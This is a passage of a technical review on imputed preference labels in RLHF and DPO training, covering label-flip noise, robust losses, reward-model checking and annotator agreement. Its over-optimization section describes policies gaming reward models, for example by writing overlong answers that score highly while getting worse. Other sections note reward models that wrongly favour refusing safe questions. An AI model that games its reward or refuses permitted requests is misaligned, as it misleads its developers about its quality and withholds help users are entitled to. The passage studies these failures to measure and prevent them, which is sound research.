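This comparison keeps the criterion the same, as a test of imputation should. But the researchers assigned criteria to pairs at random, so the source and target pairs are of the same kind. Low disagreement here is therefore weak evidence that disagreement would be low on pairs collected for another purpose.

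They also ran the selection with the real ratings instead of the estimates. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The subsets contain 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs or 50% of the HelpSteer pairs.

| Training data and method | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 14.0% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
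| All pairs, DPO | 21.1% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| All pairs, DFPO with estimated margins | 24.7% | 10.4% | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| Random subset, DPO | 19.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Subset selected with real ratings, DPO | 25.4% | 12.4% | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| Subset selected with estimated margins, DPO | 26.1% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 13.0% |

Selection with estimated margins beat training on all the pairs in every column, and it matched or beat selection with real ratings in three of the four. It may have helped that estimated margins can rank all the pairs, whereas ratings on a short scale produce many ties. The length correction may also have helped on a length-adjusted test, so the results don't establish that the estimates were more accurate than the ratings. On a second measure, in which a language model compared responses on five sets of prompts, DFPO scored slightly higher than the selected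 subset on UltraFeedback (1.25 to 1.24 with Llama and 1.33 to 1.30 with Qwen).

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the single-criterion label contradicted the overall preference. When the share of such pairs rose from 10% to 30%, the Llama model's win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.0% with DFPO, but only from 26.1% to 24.7% with selection. They argue that estimation errors directly distort DFPO's updates. That is plausible, but testing it would require running DFPO with the real ratings.

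The method also worked on sales scripts for the shopping service Taobao Live. Zhang and colleagues collected 30,000 pairs, and a language model labelled each on truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness or style. On a scale where 1 means parity with the model before preference training, the model trained on the selected half of the data scored 1.53, compared with 1.32 for a random half and 1.33 for the full set.

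#### What a wrong estimate does

An estimation error can change which pairs the policy trains on, but it never changes a recorded label. In the second example pair, suppose the model mistakenly gives the winner a helpfulness margin of +0.6 instead of −0.6. PD falls from +0.8 to −0.4, and the pair may enter the training set. Its truthfulness label is still correct, but the policy would learn from a winner that is less helpful than the loser. Because the method takes the most extreme values, it also tends to pick pairs whose estimated agreement is too high.

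Errors in the same direction can change the whole subset. Without the length corrections, the selected pairs were strongly skewed towards those in which the winning response was much longer than the losing one.

Llama models trained on the 30% of pairs with the most positive PD values scored between 0.47 and 0.63, worse than the 0.64 they scored before preference training. But this test measured overall quality, and Zhang and colleagues treat conflicts as mainly a data-quality problem. Many conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness are real trade-offs, and excluding those pairs can hurt the policy.

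### Keeping pairs on which reward models agree

Xu and colleagues apply a stricter rule. They keep a pair only if reward models score the same response higher on every criterion, a property they call reward consistency.

The first experiment tested this as a filter by taking a policy already trained for harmlessness and continuing to train it on different parts of a helpfulness dataset.

| Further training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
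|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but improved the policy's helpfulness much less. Xu and colleagues therefore developed Reward Consistency Sampling, which generates new responses to find more useful pairs.

1. The developer trains one policy for harmlessness and another for helpfulness, and uses each as an implicit reward model.
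2. For each prompt in the helpfulness dataset, a language model writes eight new responses, which join the original two.
3. Both reward models score all ten responses.
4. Among the pairs in which one response scores higher on both criteria, the developer keeps the one with the largest helpfulness margin.

DPO then trains the harmless policy on these pairs. The next table compares this policy with policies trained on data prepared in two other ways. "Combined datasets" merges the original harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, while "highest average score" picks the responses with the highest and lowest average reward without requiring agreement.

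| Training data | Harmless responses (UltraFeedback) | Helpfulness win rate (UltraFeedback) | Harmless responses (HelpSteer2) | Helpfulness win rate (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original helpfulness pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| Combined datasets | 76.5% | 63.7% | 83.3% | 52.1% |
| Highest average score | 74.6% | 66.9% | 80.8% | 55.4% |
| Reward Consistency Sampling | 84.4% | 71.1% | 84.2% | 62.9% |

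On HelpSteer2, removing the agreement requirement lowered the harmless share from 84.2% to 70.0% and raised the helpfulness win rate from 62.9% to 69.6%. The harmlessness model's outputs clearly affected the results, even though it was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose prompts are quite different from HelpSteer2's.

This doesn't prove that the verdicts were right. The policy started from the harmlessness model, whose implicit reward is high for responses that harmlessness training had made more likely. Choosing winners by that reward may simply have kept the policy close to its starting point. But the method also improved both results when Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a separate explicit reward model, which is evidence against this explanation. They did not compare either model's verdicts with human harmlessness labels on these pairs.

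They report that the winning response is not the more harmless one in 40% of HelpSteer2's original pairs. This figure also comes from the harmlessness model. Most HelpSteer2 requests are ordinary, so many pairs are probably near-ties on harmlessness, and a model choosing at random would give 50%.

Finding a pair of responses on which both criteria agree is also weak evidence that the agreement is real. With eight new responses added to the original two for each prompt, the method found such a pair for every prompt in the two-criterion experiment. But ten responses form 45 pairs, and the criteria will agree on at least one of them unless their rankings are exact opposites. If the harmlessness ranking were random, the chance of it being the exact opposite of the other ranking would be about one in 3.6 million.

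An imputation error can do more damage here than in Zhang and colleagues' method. Suppose the harmlessness model wrongly scores a detailed answer to a dangerous request higher than the other response, and the helpfulness model also scores it higher. The pair counts as consistent, and the policy is trained to prefer the dangerous answer on both criteria. If both responses are new, the pair has no human label that could contradict this. Choosing the largest of many estimated helpfulness margins also tends to select overestimates.

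Errors in favour of refusals would be hard to notice in these results. A policy that refused every dangerous request would score perfectly on harmlessness, and the helpfulness test used ordinary requests rather than safe requests that sound dangerous.

Developers can also require agreement on only some criteria. When Xu and colleagues added truthfulness as a third criterion and stopped requiring agreement on helpfulness, the harmless share rose from 62.1% to 72.3%, while the helpfulness win rate fell from 76.1% to 72.9%.

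### Conditioning on a vector of outcomes

Conflicts between criteria can remain in the training data if the policy's input specifies which response won on each criterion. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this for image generators with Multi Reward Conditional DPO, which they describe in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. They have not tested it on language models.

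Each pair of images in the data has one human label for overall preference. Four existing models score both images to supply the other outcomes. One scores visual appeal, one scores match to the prompt, and two predict human preference. The five outcomes are recorded in a list as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a tie. The generator receives this list as words, such as "win tie", along with the prompt.

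The training loss has two parts. The first makes the preferred image more likely than the other, given the preferred image's list of outcomes. The second swaps the images and reverses the list, so the generator also learns what an image with the opposite outcomes looks like. To produce a new image, the user asks for a win on every criterion or only on selected ones.

Under ideal conditions, the generator learns the implicit reward

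Σ_i w_i γ_i r_i

where r_i is an image's reward on criterion i, w_i is the criterion's weight and γ_i is the corresponding entry in the list. Take two criteria with equal weights. Image A scores 0.7 for appeal and 0.3 for matching the prompt, while image B scores 0.4 and 0.5. A's list is (1, −1), so A's combined reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and B's is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The method tells the generator to favour A given this list, which is consistent with both criteria. The conflict thus becomes a usable example of an image that wins on appeal and loses on matching the prompt.

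A wrong entry can break this consistency. If the appeal model mistakenly labels A the loser, the list becomes (−1, −1). A's combined reward is then −1.0 and B's is −0.9, but training still favours A given that list. The generator learns to associate A's visual appeal with the word "lose", so a later request for an appealing image steers it away from those features.

Jang and colleagues compared the method with alternatives, using an amount of data equal to 18% of the full dataset for each. The table shows how often each trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 generator beat the original one.

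| Training | Average of six scores | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 66.7% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| DPO, pairs without conflicts | 78.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| DPO, conflicts only | 59.0% | 56.6% | 61.9% |
| Multi Reward Conditional DPO, random pairs | 81.1% | 82.9% | 76.7% |
| Multi Reward Conditional DPO, conflicts only | 77.0% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Four of the six scores in the average come from the same models that supplied the training outcomes, so a generator that learned those models' mistakes would score higher for them. ImageReward and MPS are separate models and give a fairer comparison. The method leads DPO without conflicts by 3.7 points on ImageReward and 0.1 on MPS. Its advantage is much clearer when it is trained only on conflicts, where it beat ordinary DPO by 17.4 points on ImageReward and 12.4 on MPS.

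Learning an easy criterion can interfere with learning a harder one. To prevent this, Jang and colleagues set entries in the list to zero at random during training. Without this step, the win rate for visual appeal rose from 91.8% to 96.0%, but the win rate for matching the prompt fell from 57.6% to 49.2%. A developer could also use zero for outcomes that a reward model predicts with little confidence, but the generator then couldn't distinguish an unknown outcome from a tie.

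According to Jang and colleagues, the accuracy of the models that supply the outcomes limits how good the trained generator can be. They also found that the generator's implicit rewards matched the human label in 58.7% of test pairs and the four models' labels in 55.0% to 66.2%. The figures for the four models don't show how high the limit is, because they don't measure agreement with people's judgments on each criterion.

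## How random and systematic errors change the trained model

The damage from errors in imputed labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. Errors scattered at random across pairs mostly weaken what the policy learns, but errors concentrated on one kind of pair can teach it the opposite of what people prefer.

### Random flips

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a random fault then reverses each label with probability e, the flip rate. A label favours A if the annotator chose A and no flip followed, or if the annotator chose B and a flip did. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

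(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.25, A wins 70% of the labels instead of 90%. A model that fits them still ranks A above B, but the margin falls from 2.20 to 0.85.

Strong preferences shrink the most, because no response can win more than 75% of the labels when a quarter of them flip. A 60% preference loses half of its margin, a 90% preference loses 61% and a 99% preference loses 77%.

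More labels can make up for random flips. When people only slightly prefer one response, finding out which one they prefer takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels at a flip rate of e as it would with no flips. That is four times as many at a flip rate of 25% and 25 times as many at 40%.

If one criterion's labels contain more flips than another's, the shrunken margins can reverse a decision that combines the two criteria, just as inflated margins can.

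### A group of pairs with mostly wrong labels

Flip rates can vary widely between pairs, and an average of 25% doesn't show this. Suppose the rate is 60% in a fifth of the pairs and about 16% in the rest. Where people prefer A with probability 0.9, A wins 77% of the labels in the larger group but only 42% in the smaller one, so the model learns to prefer B there. Over all pairs, A still wins 70% of the labels, the same as it would with random flips.

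Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the mistake more likely. The majority favours B 58% of the time with ten labels from the smaller group, about 94% of the time with 100, and practically always with 10,000.

Imputed labels are especially prone to systematic errors. A person might mislabel one pair and label its near-duplicate correctly, but a reward model's scores depend only on the text, so it repeats its mistakes on similar pairs. Some of those mistakes will be scattered finely enough to act like random label flips in training. Others follow a cue such as length, or a type of prompt. If a harmlessness model wrongly scores refusals of safe questions above answers, labelling ten times as many safe questions produces ten times as many labels that favour refusing.

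### Why more imputed labels don't remove a bias

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, separate the two kinds of error in a single training step. If a developer calculates the step from N imputed labels, its expected squared error is

B² + σ²/N

where B is the gap between the average step that imputed labels produce and the average step that human labels would produce, and σ² is the variance from pair to pair. Only the second term shrinks as N grows.

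Suppose B² is 0.1 and σ² is 100. The error is 0.2 with 1,000 imputed labels and 0.101 with 100,000, and it can never fall below 0.1. Human labels with the same variance have no bias, so the error is 0.1 with 1,000 of them and 0.05 with 2,000. With only 100 human labels, the error is 1.0, far higher than with a large set of imputed labels, so imputed labels are still useful when human labels are scarce.

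Frankel and colleagues combine the two sources. With n human labels and a very large number of imputed ones, the best weight on the human labels is

B² / (B² + S/n)

where S is the part of the variance in human labels that imputed labels for the same pairs don't explain. If S is 50, the weight is 17% with 100 human labels and 95% with 10,000. The calculation assumes that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same population as the others, which isn't true when a whole block of pairs lacks human labels.

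*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a geometric example that shows why this sort of error is hard to detect from the labels. In a version adapted to responses that differ in correctness and length, people care only about correctness, but the labelling model gives correctness and length equal weight. If differences in the two features are spread evenly in all directions, the two rules disagree on 25% of the pairs. The labels fit the equal-weight rule perfectly, so a policy that learns this rule agrees with all of them, including the wrong ones. A method that looks for labels the policy contradicts would therefore miss these errors.

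Errors that depend on the order of the responses are easier to handle. A prompted judge might be wrong 10% of the time when the better response comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Shuffling the responses makes the chance of a flipped label 25% for every pair. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this equivalence. Shuffling doesn't reduce a bias towards length, because a long response is equally long in either position.

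Small biases also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns shifts in judgment that raters share because of their working conditions, considers a change in preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53, which moves the margin by 0.12. By the margin-error calculation for DPO, with β = 0.1, the relative odds of the two responses then change more than threefold.

### Policies trained on deliberately flipped labels

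To measure how label errors affect a policy, researchers flip a known share of labels and train on the result. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an early study of this kind, used a large reward model to define the correct labels for summaries and helpful dialogue. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong.

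Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error: random flips, random choices that err more often on close pairs, and independent noise added to each response's score. At equal error rates, all three did similar harm. But none consistently favoured a feature such as length, so the result doesn't extend to systematic errors. Stronger regularisation, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, didn't help.

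More recent experiments with random flips also show a steady decline. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Its win rate over the starting model was 85.4% with the original labels, 80.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. On summaries, the figures were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%.

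Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made the flips depend on the pair instead. A small model calculated each pair's flip probability from the responses' length, how predictable their wording was and the margin between them, and the researchers reversed the labels with the highest probability. They then used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter model on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which preferred and rejected responses differ sharply. Reversing 10% of the labels cut the win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%.

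That is a far steeper fall than in the experiments with random flips, but the models and data also differ, and Xu and colleagues did not run their own experiment with random flips. Accuracy on clean test pairs fell much less, from 98.9% to 93.5%. A policy can evidently still rank most existing pairs correctly while writing much worse responses.

On UltraFeedback the opposite happened, so neither accuracy nor win rate is enough on its own. With 40% of the labels reversed, the policy's accuracy was 51.9%, close to chance, yet its win rate was 64.4%, only slightly below the 67.0% it reached with the original labels. The win rate may have stayed high because the flips taught the policy a style that the judge, another language model, happened to favor.

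### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Several variants of DPO try to correct for flips during training. They differ mainly in what they assume about which labels are wrong.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) explains that conservative DPO (cDPO) replaces every hard label with a soft label of 1 − e. This limits overconfidence but doesn't undo label flips. If random flips have already reduced a 90% preference to 70%, smoothing with e = 0.25 reduces it further, to 60%.

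Robust DPO (rDPO) works in the other direction. If L is the ordinary DPO penalty for the recorded label and L′ the penalty for the reversed one, the loss is

((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.25 this is 1.5L − 0.5L′, and on average it equals the loss on the unflipped labels. The formula fails at a flip rate of 50%, when the labels contain no information. It also needs an accurate value of e, which is hard to estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that most real annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for Anthropic's combined data. That estimate may count some correct labels as noise, since the data mix two criteria.

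Unbiased DPO (UDPO), from Wang and colleagues, puts the flip formula inside the logarithm. Apart from a constant, its loss is

−ln[(1 − e)σ(d) + e(1 − σ(d))]

where d is the policy's margin in favour of the recorded winner. This almost ignores labels that the policy strongly contradicts. When d is −5 and e is 0.25, the push towards the recorded winner is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DPO. The drawback is that a policy that is confidently wrong will also ignore the labels that could correct it.

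Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu and colleagues, uses the same formula but estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as length. If the estimate is above 50%, training can push the policy towards the response labelled as worse.

The table applies these losses to the earlier example, in which people prefer A 90% of the time. It shows how strongly a policy would learn to prefer A under each loss if it could fit every group of pairs exactly. All the losses except FA-DPO use the average flip rate of 25%.

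| Loss | Random flips, 25% everywhere | Larger group, 16% flips | Smaller group, 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70% | 77% | 42% |
| cDPO | 60% | 64% | 46% |
| rDPO or UDPO | 90% | nearly 100% | 34% |
| FA-DPO with each group's true flip rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With random flips, rDPO and UDPO recover the right answer. In the smaller group, they make the error worse, because they treat a 42% preference for A as a stronger preference for B that random flips have weakened. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss also works when flip rates vary between pairs, as long as the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest true rate. The guarantee only covers rates below 50%, so it excludes the smaller group.

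The proof also assumes that people never genuinely disagree about a pair. If 70% of people prefer A and no label is wrong, assuming that 25% of labels are flipped raises the estimated preference for A to 90%.

FA-DPO could correct the labels for the smaller group, but only with the correct flip rate for that group. Labels that favour A 42% of the time fit a 90% preference with 60% flips just as well as a true 42% preference with no flips, so distinguishing the two requires information beyond the labels. Xu and colleagues show that their estimates of the flip rates converge if the policy is already accurate, and that the policy converges to the right one if the flip rates are correct, but these results give no guarantee to a developer who has neither an accurate policy nor correct flip rates.

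#### How well the corrections work

In Wang and colleagues' tests with 40% of labels flipped at random, UDPO reached a win rate of 85.6% on Anthropic's pairs, compared with 69.8% for DPO and 84.4% for rDPO. With the original labels, UDPO reached 90.8% and DPO 85.4%. FA-DPO did best when flips depended on features. With 40% of HH_Golden's labels reversed, it won 78.6% of comparisons, while the next best method, rDPO, won 54.1%. The test suited FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues chose which labels to reverse partly by length, the same feature FA-DPO used to estimate the flip rates.

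Robust training can reduce performance when the labels are fairly clean. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, policies trained to withstand unfavourable shifts in the preferences did slightly worse than the baselines at the lower noise level and better at the higher one.

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the label as it is, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. Each label keeps a weight of 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts it. They compared RW-DPO with *PLC-DPO* (2026), which treats each label as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied, and with older methods. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with random flips. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

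| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, true flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO appear immune to flipped labels, but this can't be mainly because they find the wrong labels. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels were wrong, the same share of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on them, as would happen if it chose pairs at random. RW-DPO applied more of its correction, 26–51%, to flipped pairs, yet its win rates were about the same. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. They may work by preventing the policy from fitting its training labels too closely.

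Luo and colleagues tested systematic flips only in simulations, where they knew the true preferences. With random flips, rDPO reduced the overall estimation error from 0.632 to 0.406. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the policy's ranking rule also pointed in the wrong direction, and neither rDPO nor RW-DPO corrected much of this. The error in direction was 0.591 for DPO, 0.592 for rDPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on the correct labels. For imputed labels, systematic flips are more worrying than random ones.

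### Simple rules in place of human labels

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tested labels with deliberately systematic errors. They kept a small share of the original labels in each dataset and replaced the rest with labels from simple rules. These rules favoured responses that were, for example, longer, harder to read, more positive in tone or less varied in vocabulary. A statistical model combined the rules' outputs into one label with a confidence value.

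They then trained reward models on the original labels plus the most confident new ones. The F1 score in the table is a measure of accuracy. "Re-scored" labels come from averages of UltraFeedback's ratings on separate criteria instead of its overall score.

| Dataset | Accuracy of rule-based labels | Original labels kept | F1 without added labels | Best F1 with added labels | Labels added for best F1 |
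|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, combined | 53.0% | 7,236 | 56.1% | no gain | – |
| Anthropic, combined | 53.0% | 1,448 | 53.1% | 54.1% | 1,051 |
| UltraFeedback | 56.6% | 4,828 | 64.3% | 64.7% | 476 |
| UltraFeedback | 56.6% | 2,419 | 61.3% | 63.4% | 1,890 |
| UltraFeedback, re-scored | 64.5% | 2,863 | 69.0% | 71.0% | 323 |

The extra labels helped most when original labels were scarce and the rules were fairly accurate, but adding too many lowered the score. With 2,419 original UltraFeedback labels, adding 21,242 rule-based ones gave a score of 59.3%, lower than with no rule-based labels.

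The flip formula helps explain this. Labels that are right 56.6% of the time have a flip rate of 43.4%, so even if their errors were random, each would carry only about 1.7% as much information as an original label. All 21,242 together would carry as much information as roughly 370 original labels, but they outnumbered the originals by almost nine to one in training.

The largest gain was on MT-Bench, a small set of human comparisons. Hauptvogel and colleagues had two language models write new responses and labelled them with the rules. Adding 16,522 of these pairs to 989 human-labelled ones raised the score from 71.2% to 78.2%. The test set had only 386 pairs, and choosing the best of many runs on it exaggerates the gain. The longer response was the preferred one in about 70% of MT-Bench's labelled pairs, so learning to favour length would have improved the score.

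None of these reward models was used to train a policy. A length bias that raises accuracy on existing pairs could do more harm once a policy learns to get higher scores by writing longer responses.

### Over-optimization

A reward model's score partly reflects a response's true quality and partly reflects error. A policy trained to raise the score will learn to produce both good responses and responses that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

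Just choosing the highest-scoring response has a similar effect. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed among a prompt's responses, with equal variance. On average, the highest-scoring of four responses will score 1.46 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but half of that will be error, so its true quality will be only 0.73 standard deviations above the mean.

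Here the choice still improves quality because the errors are random. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If all the source pairs contain fairly short responses and the longer one is usually better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy can then keep raising its score by writing answers far longer than anyone wants. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this, but it also prevents some real improvement.

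#### Fixed pairs and new responses

When a developer imputes labels once and trains with DPO, the set of errors is fixed. If the reward model is wrong on a quarter of Anthropic's 44,000 red-team pairs, the data contain 11,000 wrong labels however long training lasts. The policy may still generalise from them to unlabelled responses, so fixing the number of errors may not limit the harm.

Online training, as in Gupta and colleagues' method, has no such limit, because new responses keep arriving. As the policy changes, its responses look less and less like the reward model's training data. An error rate measured at the start is a poor guide to the error rate later, especially since training now rewards the policy for responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Reward Consistency Sampling is an intermediate case, because it adds new responses only once, before training.

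One remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the large model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new small reward model and then a new policy.

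Over-optimization decreased with each round, but for most methods the decrease slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safer than continuing from the latest version, which often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

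### When the labelling model is also the judge

Evaluation is circular when the reward model that supplied the labels also judges the trained policy. Any error the policy learned from that reward model then counts as an improvement.

In the example with four responses, the gain measured with the labelling model would be 1.46, twice the true gain of 0.73. Using a separate judge reduces this overestimate only to the extent that its errors are independent of the labelling model's. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain measured with the judge would still be about 1.09. Two reward models trained on similar data may well both favour longer or more confidently worded responses.

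Some experiments legitimately use the same model to label the data and judge the policies. Gao and colleagues labeled the data with a large reward model, flipped some of the labels, and then used the same model to judge how well the trained policies recovered its preferences. Wolf and colleagues likewise used the 7-billion-parameter model as both annotator and judge, but trained the policy against the smaller models. Both studies measure how well training recovers a known target, not whether people would prefer the results.

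The risk with imputed labels is greatest when no human labels exist for the missing criterion. If a developer imputes harmlessness labels with one model and then uses the same model to score the policy's harmlessness, the developer learns only that the policy followed the labels.

### Repeated relabelling

Developers sometimes repeat the process by training a new model on the reward model's labels and then using the new model to label the pairs again. Random and systematic errors change differently from round to round.

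If each round adds new random flips at rate e, the total flip rate after k rounds is

(1 − (1 − 2e)^k) / 2

If each round flips 10% of the labels at random, 18% differ from the originals after two rounds and 34% after five. By then, a 90% preference would look like a 63% preference. But a model that learns from many similar pairs can correct for random flips, because it learns the preference that most of the labels share.

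The same averaging makes systematic errors worse. In the earlier example, A wins 77% of the labels in four-fifths of the pairs and 42% in the rest, although most people prefer A in both groups. If a new model is fitted to these labels and its higher-scoring response is recorded as the winner of each pair, every pair in the larger group gets the right label and every pair in the smaller group gets the wrong one. The share of labels that favour A rises from 70% to 80% overall but falls from 42% to zero in the smaller group. A developer who checked only the overall share would think that relabelling had worked, and the next model would learn the error with no correct labels in the smaller group to offset it.

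Keeping the predicted probabilities would prevent this jump but leave the smaller group at 42%. Further rounds can't correct that figure because they add no information about what people prefer. In Wolf and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, each round added new labels from the model that defined the right answer, and these labels could correct the small reward models' errors.

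## Checking imputed labels and choosing which human labels to collect

The most direct way to check imputed labels is to compare them with labels that people have already supplied. A developer takes doubly labelled pairs, which have human labels on two or more criteria, hides the labels for one criterion, and counts how many the reward model predicts correctly. If the annotators of both datasets followed the same instructions, any loss of accuracy comes from input shift.

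### Datasets with labels to hide

PKU-SafeRLHF is suitable for testing helpfulness or harmlessness labels because Ji and colleagues had the same pairs judged on both criteria. MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also covers truthfulness. It has 5,323 prompts and 227 crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025).

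HelpSteer has human ratings on five criteria, but some are easy to predict from the others. Wang and colleagues report a correlation with helpfulness of 0.63 for coherence and 0.24 for complexity. If the differences in ratings between two responses have the same correlations and are normally distributed, helpfulness and coherence favour the same response in 72% of pairs. A model that predicted only helpfulness could therefore match 72% of the coherence labels, compared with 58% of the complexity labels. The developer should compare the imputed labels with labels copied from helpfulness, and report accuracy separately for pairs where the two criteria favour different responses, since copying gets all of those wrong.

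*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check whether individual responses were safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it flagged 82% of the responses that annotators had chosen as safer. In the Anthropic pairs, it rated 87% of the rejected responses safe. Testing a reward model on hidden harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF therefore mostly measures whether it can identify the worse of two harmful responses. The result is weak evidence of how well it compares two acceptable responses, and most of the empty harmlessness cells in Anthropic's helpfulness set probably belong to pairs of that kind.

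Some of the human labels look wrong too. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to hide a license plate in order to steal gas. The response labelled safer suggests putting the plate in the trunk, while the other only asks whether anything would help. A reward model that scores the second response as safer is arguably right, so it is worth rereading a sample of the disagreements before counting them all as model errors.

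### Hiding whole blocks

The simplest version of the test hides a random fifth of the labels. This overstates the reward model's accuracy, because the model was trained on pairs very similar to the hidden ones. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected three to six responses to each prompt and made every possible pair from them, so a prompt with six responses has 15 pairs. If a random fifth of those labels are hidden, 98% of the hidden pairs have a third response that the training data compares with both members of the pair. A reward model that has learned that A beats C and C beats B can predict that A beats B without having learned what makes responses helpful in general.

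Real gaps cover whole blocks of pairs, so the test should hide whole blocks too.

| What the developer hides | What the reward model has still seen | What the test imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | The same prompts and responses in other pairs | Labels lost by chance |
| All pairs for some prompts | Similar prompts and the same response models | New prompts in the same project |
| All pairs about some kinds of harm | Other kinds of harm | A new subject |
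| All pairs with responses from one model | The same prompts, answered by other models | Responses from a new model |
| Every label in the dataset | Pairs from another project only | Imputation between projects |

Ji and colleagues sorted responses into 19 categories of harm, which are convenient blocks to hide. Some categories overlap, and the developer should hide those together. For example, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, so hiding only one would leave many similar pairs in the training data.

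Each block gives only one measurement of how accurate the reward model is on a new subject, however many pairs the block contains. A developer can hold out each block in turn, retrain the model on the rest and look at how much accuracy varies. If accuracy averages 68% over 15 blocks but falls to 45% on one, the lower figure may better predict accuracy on a target unlike anything in the source.

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with Anthropic's two datasets, accuracy was roughly ten points lower on the combinations of dataset and criterion missing from training, although synthetic labels may explain part of the difference.

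### Rater agreement and the highest possible accuracy

People often disagree about which response is better, so an accuracy of 70% is better than it sounds. Dai and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments. When annotators gave a single overall verdict, agreement fell to 61.65%.

Their reward models did better than this. On test data pooled from three rounds of collection, the helpfulness model matched 73.95% of the labels and the safety model 70.44%. This doesn't require superhuman judgment. If 80% of annotators prefer response A, two annotators chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts A matches a random annotator 80% of the time.

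The best possible model agrees with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, by an amount that depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Let p be the share of annotators who choose the more popular response in a pair. Two annotators agree on that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible model matches one annotator with probability p.

If every pair is equally contentious, 69% agreement means that p is 0.81, so the ceiling is 81%. At the other extreme, if annotators are unanimous on 38% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is still 69%, but the ceiling is also 69%. By the same reasoning, the ceiling for Dai and colleagues' safety labels is between 67% and 79%.

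A helpfulness model with 74% accuracy could be close to the highest accuracy possible given how often annotators disagree, or about seven points below it. If that ceiling is 81%, a model that matches 70% of individual labels picks the more popular response in about 82% of pairs. Using the majority vote of three annotators as the test label would raise the ceiling from 81% to 90%, so accuracies measured against individual labels and against majority votes aren't comparable.

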